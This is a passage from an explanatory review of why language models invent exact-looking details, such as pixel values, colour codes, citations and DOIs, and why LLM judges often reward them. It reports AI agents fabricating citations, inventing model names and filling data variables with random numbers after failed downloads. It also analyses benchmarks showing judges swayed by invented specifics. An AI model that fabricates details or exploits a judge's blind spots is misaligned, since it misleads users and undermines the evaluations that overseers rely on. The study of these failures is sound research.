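Design reviews also differ from exams in that a vague answer can earn credit. According to the preprint, bluffs are often specific, giving "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be honest. An exam that asks for a date gives the vague answer no marks. But a reviewer who writes "generous padding" has made a true and useful comment, which earned full marks for spacing under the sign-up rubric. In a rubric like that, the incentive to invent details comes mainly from a bonus for exactness, and giving credit for "I don't know" would not remove it.

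### Common values and half-remembered facts

Incentives may explain why a model guesses, but Kalai and colleagues also trace part of the problem to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They prove that, under simplified conditions, a pretrained model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate of invention should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20 per cent of the birthdays it is asked for. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because these appear so often. The result applies to models before later training, which can reduce such errors.

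The padding of a particular sign-up page may not appear in the training data, but padding, unlike birthdays, follows a pattern. Many designers use multiples of 4 or 8 pixels, so 16 and 24 are far more common than 19 or 23. A model trained on millions of stylesheets can therefore produce a believable value without measuring anything.

Response B's other details are equally conventional. The color #3B82F6 is a standard blue in versions 2 and 3 of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, where a font weight of 600 is named "semibold". Inter is a common typeface for interfaces. All of these guesses might be right for a page built with Tailwind. But response B is a constructed example, so it can only illustrate what a default might look like.

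Some real outputs hint that models fall back on defaults. In the font tests by Zhou and colleagues, the models that kept answering "regular" may have been choosing the most common style, and the travel-booking agent's invented flight numbers look like placeholders from sample data. Neither study was designed to test whether defaults were the cause.

The distance of "approximately 392 kilometres" in the catalogue by Kuznetsov and colleagues came from ClimSight, a system that answers questions about local climate. The researchers attribute the figure to the model's priors, meaning what it absorbed in training, though this is an inference. The figure seems different from a default, which is a common value that the model might give for many cities. It was close to the truth for one particular city, so the model had probably learned some geography and stated the distance too exactly.

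Other incidents in the catalogue look more like the model filling gaps with familiar patterns. When an agent did not know the exact name of a climate model, it often made up a plausible one, and the developers now check every name against the archive before a search. In one literature review, an agent cited 21 DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), 7 of which had never appeared in its search results. Some contained formatting errors that the researchers trace to the model's training.

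Learned defaults don't explain why some agents, after failed downloads, filled variables named like climate-model output with numbers from a random-number generator. These cases look closer to PhantomFill's compulsory form, since the next step of the analysis needed data. The researchers' rule is that such systems must accept "unknown" as an answer.

Defaults are therefore a plausible source of invented design details, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers could test this by showing a model copies of one page with padding of 18, 20, 22, 26 and 28 pixels and asking for the value each time. If it kept answering "24px", the number would be a default. If its answers rose with the true padding but missed by a few pixels, it would be estimating the padding inaccurately. A model might also do both, estimating about 22 and then choosing the nearest common value. No published study appears to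 have run this test on design reviews.

### Fabrication in research reports, and the question of intent

All three pressures apply to deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Readers expect a complete report, a grader may reward thoroughness, and the model can draw on many plausible names and figures to fill gaps.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies the failures of these agents. "Strategic content fabrication" is the largest of its five categories for the writing stage, at 18.95 per cent, ahead of departures from the requested content at 10.73 per cent.

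The percentages seem to be shares of the failures that the coders identified. If so, nearly one failure in five was a fabrication, but the share of reports containing a fabrication could be higher or lower, because a report would count once for each failure in it and not at all if it had none.

Fabrication rates also vary between systems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audited 800 analyses from eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and found 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns, or about 16 per analysis. The eight systems had broadly similar weaknesses but differed most in patterns related to fabrication. The paper attributes this to differences in model capability. That explanation seems incomplete, because in PhantomFill, Haiku 4.5 refused a form that the larger Sonnet 4.6 usually filled with invented details.

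The word "strategic" suggests a purpose, which readers can't establish from a finished report. They can establish that a claim has no support and makes the report look more thorough. The model might have written that claim because it was trying to impress a reader, because the phrase is common in such reports, or because it built on an unsupported assumption from several steps earlier.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) gives evidence for the last of these. It checked the intermediate steps and final reports of six agents on tasks chosen to expose hallucinations. It traces failures to errors that spread from one step to the next, and to biases such as anchoring, which means relying too heavily on early information. An invented figure in the final report may therefore have begun as a small early mistake, with no attempt to deceive.

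On PhantomFill's support tickets, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available but invented the customer's sentiment in the same form. The model could clearly recognise missing evidence, so ignorance of the gap is a poor explanation. A plan to mislead is also a poor explanation, because a model with such a plan would have had reason to invent the quotation too. The type of field better explains why it invented one detail and not the other.

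Evidence from inside a model could narrow the possibilities further. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found signals of accuracy and uncertainty in models' internal activity. Such a signal might show that a model was uncertain about "24px" when writing it. That would not show an intention to deceive, since a student who guesses on an exam is uncertain too.

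## Do judges prefer answers with invented specifics?

Invented details raise a model's score only if the judge gives credit for them. Several older judges do, including some small models trained specifically for judging. With stronger general-purpose models as judges, added specifics rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality. All of this evidence comes from text, and none of it involves invented pixel values or colour codes.

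### Where "concreteness bias" comes from

The term "concreteness bias" goes back to Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, who listed citations, numbers and technical terms among the details that sway a judge. They ran six models as judges on existing benchmarks, guessed which feature of the wrong answer had misled the models when they chose wrongly, and tested each guess on further examples. They kept a guess only if the feature lowered most models' accuracy. Concreteness did, but bullet points, a friendly tone and overlap with the wording of the question did not.

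The researchers then built 80 pairs of answers covering six biases. In each pair, the worse answer has the feature that might tempt a judge, and the researchers edited the pairs until they all agreed which answer was objectively better. They kept the longer answer under twice the length of the shorter one, except in pairs that test length bias, because one of their own judges had begun to favour long answers above that ratio.

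In one pair of answers to "Is exercise good for mental health?", the better answer says that regular exercise can help and suggests trying it. The worse one cites a 2019 study published by the APA, gives a threshold of 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week, and claims that this can even cure symptoms. GPT-4o chose the better answer, but GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and three specialised judges chose the worse one. Two of the specialised judges, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, favoured its specifics in their explanations. Auto-J called it more accurate because it referred to a specific study, and Prometheus 2 praised its "clear, quantifiable measure" of exercise. Neither explanation questioned whether the study existed or supported the claim.

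Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favoured the better answer in the concreteness test and in a related test that uses requests with a missing text.

| Judge | Concreteness (14 pairs, 28 verdicts) | Missing text (13 pairs, 26 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.3 | 65.4 |
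| Phi-3-medium | 78.6 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 30.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9 | 3.8 |
| PandaLM (specialised judge) | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 100.0 | 53.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 71.4 | 84.6 |

With samples this small, one verdict changes a score by more than three percentage points. GPT-4o made two mistakes on concreteness. GPT-3.5 was right 17 times and Mixtral 12 times, and neither result is clearly different from the 14 expected by chance. The test therefore shows that these two models can't be relied on to reject a bad answer that contains specifics, but not that they prefer specifics. PandaLM's result is much clearer, since it chose the specific but worse answer in 24 of 28 verdicts.

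### Content invented about a missing text

The second column of the table is more relevant to the sign-up example. Suppose a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text. The model should ask for the text or say that there is nothing to summarise. Park and colleagues use the term "empty reference bias" for a judge's preference for an answer that summarises an imagined text instead.

To reject the summary, a judge has to notice that nothing in the input supports it, because there is no text for the summary to contradict. The same is true of response B's "24px", which the screenshot neither confirms nor refutes. However, a missing text should be much easier to notice than a missing measurement, because the whole input is absent rather than one property of it.

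Most of the judges did worse on this test than on concreteness. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 50.0 per cent, and Mixtral chose the honest answer once in 26 verdicts. It seems more likely that GPT-4o was consistently right about some pairs and wrong about others than that it was guessing, because on another benchmark it gave the same verdict whichever answer came first about 90 per cent of the time.

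Reward models give an answer a numerical score without a written explanation. Their results suggest that the two tests measure different abilities. FsfairX made no mistakes on concreteness but got only 53.8 per cent on the missing texts, where Eurus did better.

Training can move the two abilities in opposite directions. Park and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B as a judge on about 268,000 examples of ordinary human preference data. Its accuracy on concreteness rose from 53.6 to 92.9 per cent, but its accuracy on missing texts fell from 61.5 to 34.6 per cent, a drop of only seven verdicts. Adding counterexamples to the training data raised both. A judge that catches wrong details therefore may not catch unsupported ones.

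The researchers say they wrote or edited many of the bad answers themselves, so models may not produce such answers in normal use. They also tested only comparisons between two answers. A judge that uses a rubric often sees one response at a time, and invented details might seem either more impressive or more suspicious beside a plain alternative.

### JudgeBiasBench: a larger test

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the FontBench team) tested 18 judges for 12 biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. For each bias, they took 500 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked the better answer. The concreteness bias covers numbers, technical terms and other specific details, but citations are treated as a separate bias. The benchmark has no test with missing texts.

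For the concreteness test, Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to remove specifics from the better answer in each pair and add them to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. In the paper's example, which asks whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, the better answer says only that 0.9 is greater, while the worse one says that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 362 on which it still agreed with the original human preference.

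Their measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

Bias Sensitivity Rate = verdicts correct before and wrong after / verdicts correct before

DeepSeek-R1, for example, judged about 300 of the 362 original pairs correctly. After the rewriting it got 30 of those wrong, a rate of 30 / 300 = 10 per cent. The formula leaves out pairs that the judge got wrong before the rewriting, because those mistakes may come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. An earlier benchmark, CALM, measured only whether a judge's verdicts stayed consistent. Zhou and colleagues point out that this cannot separate a biased verdict from one that was wrong anyway.

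The verdict counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the rate from a separate test, in which the rewriting made the worse answer longer.

| Judge | Correct before | Wrong after | Rate for concreteness (%) | Rate for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 286 | 4 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 287 | 5 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
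| o4-mini | 304 | 17 | 5.6 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 300 | 30 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 248 | 31 | 12.5 | 41.2 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 199 | 61 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 240 | 109 | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 220 | 151 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Auto-J 13B | 233 | 175 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a single verdict, so their order means nothing. The gap between them and Auto-J is very large. Developers trained Auto-J and Prometheus 2 for judging, and the researchers suggest this kind of training may teach a judge to rely on superficial cues.

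They also say that reasoning before the verdict makes judges more robust. The concreteness results fit that explanation poorly. DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models they name, has a rate seven times as high as Kimi K2, which has the lowest rate and isn't among the reasoning models they name.

Ordinary accuracy is not a reliable guide either. Two of the reward models tested, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, judged 82.0 and 80.1 per cent of the original pairs correctly, but their rates for concreteness were 18.9 and 7.9 per cent respectively. A developer choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the first, which specifics sway more easily.

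### What the low rates mean

A rate of 1.4 per cent could suggest that good judges have stopped falling for specifics. But the filtering makes it hard to generalise from these figures. The researchers discarded 138 of the 500 concreteness pairs because Gemini 2.5 Pro did not choose the answer that people had preferred. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- The rewriting had made the worse answer genuinely better.
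- Gemini would have disagreed with the human preference even before the rewriting.
- The added specifics had fooled Gemini.

The filter was meant to catch the first kind of pair. The benchmark should measure the third kind, but the published results don't show how many of the 138 pairs belong to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro would score close to zero on the remaining pairs because its own verdicts determined which pairs were kept. Other strong models probably make some of the same errors, and if so, the filter has lowered their rates too.

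The researchers had two people check a sample of the data. They found that all 12 concreteness pairs in it contained the added specifics and preserved the original order of quality. But the sample came from the 362 pairs that passed the filter, so the check doesn't cover the discarded ones.

Filtering can't be the whole explanation, though. The same filter removed even more of the length-bias pairs (209 of 500), yet the same strong judges still had rates between 11 and 31 per cent. The filler tests described earlier found smaller effects, but they used other judges and measures. In JudgeBiasBench, extra length sways the strong models considerably more than extra specifics do, while specifics sway Auto-J and Prometheus 2 at least as much as length does.

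The rate may also overstate bias, because it ignores verdicts that change in the other direction. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Many of those changes could be due to inconsistency or side effects of the rewriting. For GPT-3.5 the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is hard to explain without a bias towards the altered answers.

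A bigger difficulty for the sign-up example is that people had already judged one answer in every pair to be better. A low rate therefore means that specifics rarely outweigh an existing difference in quality. Responses A and B have no such difference, because they make the same three points and differ only in their unsupported values.

Suppose a judge adds half a point out of ten whenever an answer contains exact values. If the better answer deserves 8 and the worse one, which has exact values, deserves 6, the bonus raises the worse answer to 6.5 and it still loses. If both answers deserve 7, the one with exact values wins by 7.5 to 7. This judge could have a Bias Sensitivity Rate of zero and still prefer response B every time.

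Some scores in JudgeBiasBench suggest that effects like this exist. The paper measured how much higher, on average, each of seven reward models scored the better answer than the worse one. This gap shrank after the rewriting for all seven, including those that rarely changed their verdicts. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most robust, it fell from 9.15 to 8.54. The averages combine nine biases, so they don't show how much of the change came from specifics.

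Strong judges could also reject the worse answer in these pairs without considering whether its specifics had support. That answer still had its original weaknesses, and in the example with 0.110 and 0.90 the arithmetic is plainly wrong. A judge can't reject Response B this way, because its colour roughly matches the button and its other values are plausible.

The results are also becoming dated, since none of the judges in the table came out in 2026. A newer model might detect more invented details, but it would still have to recognize when a claim lacks support, which judging the concreteness pairs doesn't require.

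### Citations and other signs of authority

JudgeBiasBench tests citations separately, under the name authority bias. The example again uses 0.9 and 0.11, but this time the worse answer attributes its claim to the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)". The researchers kept 380 of the 500 pairs after the same filtering.

The rates were 3.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.6 for o4-mini, 5.8 for Kimi K2 and 10.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Weaker judges again did worse, with 28.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 28.9 for JudgeLM-7B. Citations swayed Kimi K2 about four times as often as other specifics did, whereas GPT-3.5 was more susceptible to the other specifics. So a judge that is rarely swayed by invented numbers may be swayed more often by invented sources.

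These results show only that the appearance of a source can change a verdict. They do not quite measure how judges treat fake citations, because Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the references into the answers and the researchers do not report checking which of them exist. Citing a real work that does not support the claim would be a different fault from citing a work that does not exist. The test also has the same limits as the concreteness test, since the filter removed pairs that changed Gemini's verdict.

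### An automated search for biases

The two benchmarks described so far start from a list of biases that people drew up. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to look for new ones. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answers in a dataset to appeal to a known bias. The judge under study then chooses between the right and wrong answers and explains its choices. Whenever it chooses wrongly, the judge explains its reasoning again in more depth, and the teacher tries to name the tendency behind the mistake.

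To test a newly named tendency, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Each rewrite must keep the final answer and change only the reasoning and style. If the judge then makes more errors, the researchers accept the tendency as a bias.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, the search produced three descriptions that are close to the subject here:

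- Specificity bias is a preference for specific information over general information, even when the general information is more widely applicable or relevant.
- Falsifiability bias is a preference for detailed and specific answers even if they are false or impossible to verify.
- Fictional information bias is a preference for detailed but fabricated information, especially when the correct answer is that the information is unavailable.

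The last two describe a preference for fabricated precision almost exactly. But the paper gives no error rate for any of the three, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was a poor judge even before the rewriting. It chose the wrong answer in 48.6 per cent of the original pairs and in an average of 53.1 per cent after rewriting for its accepted biases, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The names and definitions are also the teacher's interpretation of the judge's explanations, which may not reflect why the judge made its choices.

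There is a better measurement for Qwen3-8B, which the search found tends to favour answers that look more precise or detailed, even if the precision is incorrect. The teacher called this "accuracy bias", though it is a preference for answers that look accurate. When the teacher rewrote the wrong answers to exploit this preference, the judge's error rate rose from 36.7 to 46.4 per cent, or about 60 more errors in 620 pairs. The error rate rose by 11.1 points on knowledge questions, 15.6 on reasoning and only 4.2 on mathematics, and did not change on code.

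Length may account for part of that increase. Lai and colleagues ran a separate check on two other judges, using a different dataset and a mixture of biases, and found that rewriting made the wrong answers about a third longer. The error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.9 to 46.4 per cent with the rewritten answers, but fell to 27.9 per cent when the researchers cut them back to about their original length. Mistral 7B's error rate rose from 34.7 to 54.7 per cent, then fell to 36.1 per cent with the shortened answers.

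Some of the increase remained after they shortened the answers, so they conclude that length is not the main cause. But most of the increase disappeared, which makes that conclusion hard to accept as it stands. Shortening an answer also removes some of the added details, so the check can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten rewritten versions of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in all, and kept only the 1,341 on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer whichever answer came first. They then removed 163 pairs in which both answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178. Kimi K2's error rate rose from 27.4 per cent on the original JudgeBench to 56.0 per cent on JudgeBench-Pro, and GPT-4o's rose from 36.7 to 74.7 per cent.

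Kimi K2 appears almost unaffected by specifics in JudgeBiasBench but does worse than guessing in JudgeBench-Pro. The two tests differ in several ways, and JudgeBench-Pro mixes ten biases, so it does not isolate the effect of specifics. Still, much of the contrast is probably due to filtering, because JudgeBiasBench discarded the pairs that misled a strong model, while JudgeBench-Pro kept only those that did. Neither 1.4 nor 56.0 per cent is an estimate of how often Kimi K2 would misjudge ordinary answers.

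### Evidence for the opposite preference

Some findings suggest that judges prefer simpler answers. In the same small Qwen model, the automated search also found a "clarity bias" towards concise answers, even if they contain less detail, and a "simplification bias" towards simple explanations, even when a complex one is more accurate. In another run, it found both a simplification bias and a complexity bias in Mistral 7B.

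One judge could have both tendencies, for example by favouring detail in product descriptions and brevity in mathematical proofs. But two opposite tendencies could also both pass the test by chance, because it accepts any bias that raises the error rate at all. One accepted bias for Qwen3-8B raised its error rate from 36.7 to 37.1 per cent, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620.

A preference for concise answers also differs from a preference for vague ones. "The button is mid-blue" is short and about as specific as the screenshot supports. "The colours work well together" is vague, because a reviewer could be more specific from the screenshot. A judge can sensibly prefer the first sentence to "#3B82F6", but if it prefers the second, it is rewarding vagueness instead of false precision. Neither of the biases that Lai and colleagues describe distinguishes between these cases.

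In the concreteness pairs, the plain answer was also the better one, so FsfairX's perfect score on them does not show that it prefers plain answers. Testing whether a judge prefers plain or specific answers requires comparing answers that are equally good apart from how exact they are. None of these three studies reports such a comparison for specifics.

The judge's own preference matters most when it gives an overall mark and has to decide how much exactness is worth. Under the sign-up rubric, specific measurements or values earn two points, so even a judge that preferred plain answers would have to give those points to response B unless it had reason to doubt that the values were real.

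## Why does a judge let an uncheckable detail through?

A judge can refuse credit for an invented value only if it can find out that the value is unsupported. Often it has no evidence to check against, and sometimes it has the evidence but its rubric doesn't require a check. Experiments with people suggest another possible reason. Exact details make a speaker seem better informed, though nobody has shown that model judges reason this way.

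### One colour code, four judges

Suppose the button on the sign-up page is really #2F7AE5, and response B again gives it as "#3B82F6". The invented code has 12 units too much red, 8 too much green and 17 too much blue, but both colors are mid-blues.

The first judge receives only the response. It can confirm that the code has six valid digits and stands for a blue, which is a believable colour for a button, but it cannot check the code against the page. The model that checks criteria in *V-Rubrics* has the same limitation because it works without the image. The accurate verdict would be "cannot tell", but a yes-or-no criterion does not allow that answer.

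The second judge also has a reference answer, a good response written in advance, which praises the short form and the prominent button but does not mention colour. If the judge rejects every detail missing from the reference, it will also reject the true observation that the button reads "Create account", but if it accepts everything that doesn't conflict with the reference, it will accept the colour code.

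The third judge has the screenshot, but it probably can't identify exact shades any better than the model that wrote the review. So it confirms that the button is roughly the stated colour and gives credit for the exact shade.

The fourth judge has a tool that samples pixels and would return #2F7AE5. But its rubric awards the two points to any response that "gives specific measurements or values". The response does, so the judge follows the rubric correctly when it awards the points without using the tool. A more capable judge following the same rubric would award them too.

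A judge that can see the evidence may still reach the wrong verdict. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave model judges the code of two web pages built for the same request, along with screenshots if the model accepted images. The best model agreed with the expert verdict on 70.3 per cent of 654 pairs, compared with 84.6 per cent for human judges. When the models scored each page separately, the highest agreement was 63.9 per cent.

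Those models are from 2025, and they were choosing between pages, not checking a review. But Li and colleagues also found that judges given only the code were too generous when deciding whether a page could perform a given task. Their precision was low, meaning that many of the tasks they accepted as possible were not.

### What judges miss when they have the image

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the third judge. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has over 4,000 altered outputs covering 40 kinds of alteration. More than half are generated images, and the rest are written answers to questions about images, which are closer to a design review.

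Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers and then altered them, and people checked each alteration. This produced 1,253 answers with a fault that should lower the score and 473 with a harmless change, such as a paraphrase. In 83 of the faulty answers, the fault is a "phantom detail", a plausible object that the image does not contain. One original answer describes a lamppost and pedestrians with umbrellas on a rainy street. The altered version adds a glowing "Walk" signal to the lamppost and a red shopping bag to one pedestrian.

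Four models acted as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers tested three ways of judging and defined a miss for each:

- Scoring one answer: the judge gives the faulty answer the same score as the original.
- Pairwise comparison: the judge sees both answers and does not choose the original as the only winner.
- Scoring against a reference: the judge has the original as a reference and still gives the faulty answer full marks.

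The table shows the range, in per cent, across the four judges for written answers. "Named qualities" means the judge rated the answer separately on qualities such as relevance, clarity and visual grounding (how far the answer relies on what the image shows).

| Way of judging | Faults missed | Harmless changes that did not affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no criteria | 32.3–44.1 | 43.1–50.0 |
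| One answer, general rubric | 36.6–47.6 | 42.0–48.0 |
| One answer, named qualities | 24.6–33.3 | 26.3–42.5 |
| Two answers, no criteria | 13.1–22.8 | 12.8–18.3 |
| Two answers, named qualities | 11.6–15.7 | 12.3–22.2 |
| One answer and a reference | 15.1–21.8 | 17.3–26.1 |

A judge that scored a single answer without being given named qualities to assess missed between a third and a half of the faults, except for generated images, where it missed 56.3 per cent.

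These rates combine all the kinds of fault. Khan and colleagues report that judges were often insensitive to invented content that contradicts the image. When judges scored one answer at a time, one of the two hardest categories was visual grounding, which includes phantom details and wrong objects, colours and positions.

Judges would probably miss invented colour codes more often than invented objects, because they can look at the image and see that an object isn't there. FOCUS does not test this.

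Comparing two answers may solve less of the problem than it appears to. As the last column of the table shows, harmless changes also affected the verdict in most pairwise comparisons, about as often as faults did. A judge that reacts to nearly every difference will catch most faults without necessarily recognising them as faults. The two answers were also identical apart from the alteration, which made any change easy to find, whereas two independently written reviews would differ in almost every sentence.

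Another weakness of the measure for single answers is that the researchers count a fault as missed only if the score stays the same. A judge that rewarded invented precision by raising the score for a phantom detail would therefore count as having noticed the fault.

The reference test was easy for a similar reason. The reference was the original answer. When the researchers used a newly generated reference with different wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate rose from 15.1 to 18.8 per cent and Qwen's from 21.8 to 23.1. Those references still covered the same content. A reference that leaves out colour would give the judge less to check a stated colour against.

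Two results are relevant to the fourth judge. First, asking may help, because judges missed less when the prompt named the qualities to rate, and the definition of visual grounding told them to treat claims that the image can't verify as weakly grounded. But a judge that gives several ratings has more chances to change one, and harmless changes also affected those ratings more often. Second, judges sometimes mentioned a fault in their explanation without lowering the score, mostly when scoring a single answer.

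### Why exact claims are harder to reject

A judge can mark down "the spacing is generous" for vagueness from the sentence alone, but it needs the actual padding value to mark down "the padding is 24px" as false. An exact claim therefore loses credit only when the judge has evidence against it or a rule about unsupported claims.

The sign-up rubric gives two points for specific values and has no penalty for inventing them. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the judge flags an invented detail when one is present. If a flagged detail earns nothing, the expected gain from inventing one is:

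2 × (1 − d)

With d = 0.6, inventing a value earns 0.8 points on average, while leaving it out always earns 0. The gain disappears only if the judge catches every invention.

One type of fault in FOCUS shows how a judge could learn to favour specific descriptions even when the evidence doesn't support them. In 67 answers, FOCUS replaces a specific description with a vaguer one that is still true, so "a woman is in a Tesla" becomes "a woman is in a vehicle". It is fair to deduct marks for this because the image shows which car it is. Replacing "#3B82F6" with "mid-blue" looks like the same fault, but it would correct the review. To tell the two cases apart, a judge has to check how much detail the image supports.

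A judge without evidence could reject every claim it can't confirm, but it would then also reject correct details, such as a code that the reviewer had measured with a tool. Rubric questions also tend to be about whether a response contains something, and the natural answer is "yes" when it's on the page.

People also seem inclined to accept what they are told. *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) describes earlier studies in which people tended to believe information even when it was clearly flagged as false. The closest evidence for model judges is the missing-text test by Park and colleagues, but the judges in that test chose between two answers, so it doesn't establish how a judge treats a single unsupported value.

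### Looking convincing and being true

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues more generally that generative models learn to produce output people find plausible, which makes false output more convincing. A convincing appearance is then weaker evidence of truth. The paper is about scientific results, but the argument also applies to a judge's verdict.

They express it with Bayes's theorem, which gives the odds that a claim is true after a judge finds it convincing:

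odds after = odds before × P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. True claims usually look convincing, so the top is close to 1 and the ratio depends mostly on the bottom, which is how often false claims look convincing. If they look convincing as often as true claims do, the ratio is 1 and the judge's approval provides no evidence that a claim is true.

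For example, suppose 10 per cent of the colour codes in a set of reviews are right. The acceptance rates below are invented for illustration.

| Judge | Accepts right codes | Accepts wrong codes | Likelihood ratio | Accepted codes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has only the screenshot | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 10.3% |
| Uses a pixel-sampling tool | 98% | 1% | 98 | 91.6% |

If the judge with the screenshot approves a code, the chance that the code is right rises from 10 to 10.3 per cent. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a similar example, also with illustrative figures, from their field, the reconstruction of images from brain activity. If the test is whether a reconstruction looks realistic, and 95 per cent of genuine ones and 90 per cent of spurious ones do, genuine reconstructions pass 1.06 times as often as spurious ones. If the test is to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, and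 genuine reconstructions succeed 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, genuine ones pass 90 times as often.

The researchers use "phantom evidence" to mean the difference between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they actually have. If a judge accepts 95 per cent of wrong codes, a code that fits the button is unremarkable, but it can seem like a remarkable hit because an exact code is one of millions. The researchers say the gap has no absolute value because its size depends on how many possibilities the reader has in mind.

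They also argue that polishing a result can't add evidence. Information about the button's colour passes from the page to the screenshot, then to the response, then to the verdict. Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no later step can contain more information about the page than an earlier one. Adding digits therefore gives the judge no new information about the page unless they come from a fresh measurement. To learn more about the page than the response contains, the judge needs another source, such as the screenshot or the stylesheet.

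This part of the argument is sound, and the paper acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The claim that training for plausibility makes false output more convincing is empirical, and the paper's evidence for it is thin. It cites a study in which reviewers mistook 32 per cent of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones, but that measures whether people can tell who wrote an abstract, not whether they can tell if its findings are true. The main worked example comes from the authors' own research, as the paper points out, and part of it rests on a preprint that was still under review.

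Training could also have the opposite effect, because the easiest way to convince a judge that can check an answer may be to get it right. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this for tests that a fake can't easily pass, such as a machine-checked proof. So the danger depends on what the judge can check, and for colour codes it is greatest when the judge has no way to measure the colour.

The FOCUS results allow a rough test of how informative real verdicts are. An unchanged score after an alteration should be a sign that the alteration was harmless. With no criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score after 43.4 per cent of harmless changes and 32.3 per cent of faults, so an unchanged score was about 1.3 times as likely after a harmless change as after a fault. That ratio is about 1.1 both for scoring against a reference and for pairwise comparison with no criteria.

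These low ratios fit the argument, but the calculation is crude because it ignores the size and direction of each score change. It wouldn't show that a judge took two points off for faults but only one for harmless edits.

A judge may also share the habits of the model it is judging. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that such a judge will let more false claims through if it considers only the output's appearance. If a model writes #3B82F6 from habit, a judge trained on similar text might find it believable for the same reason. No study in this area appears to have tested this with colour codes.

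### How exact details affect people

In human conversation, precision can be a reasonable sign of knowledge. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people gave under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. People were also more confident in those estimates, but the number of figures gave information beyond their stated confidence. A person who says "63" instead of "about 60" often has a reason to be that precise, whereas a language model can write "63" without one.

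In a study by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues, audience members gave participants suggestions such as "$60" or "$63", and participants then chose who would advise them in later rounds, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Participants clearly preferred the more precise advisers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

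Zhang and Schwarz (2013) summarise their earlier finding that people rely more on precise statements, but not when they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. By analogy, a judge might give less credit for "24px" if told that the reviewer had no measuring tool. This is a conjecture, since a model may not draw the same inferences about a speaker as a person would.

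Research on testimony has studied the effect of details that have little to do with the question at hand. In an experiment from *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), people read about a civil case in which a car had hit a pedestrian. How detailed one side's testimony was compared with the other's affected whom they believed and how much negligence they assigned to each party.

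Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a second study, from 1989, that had a much more striking result. Students read a summary of a criminal trial in which the prosecution's eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and the defence's eyewitness said it was someone else. In one version, the defence's eyewitness said the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In the other, she named a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi.

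When the prosecution's witness said that she couldn't remember the items, 47 per cent of the students voted guilty in the version without the detail and 6 per cent in the version with it. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect. The students apparently took the detail as a sign of a better memory for the culprit's face, but only when the other witness had been asked for it and couldn't give it.

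If model judges behaved the same way, response B's code might make little difference next to a plain "mid-blue". It could matter more under a rubric that asks for specific values, because response A would then be marked down for lacking them. This comparison is also speculative, and the human results are mixed. Bell notes that four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty.

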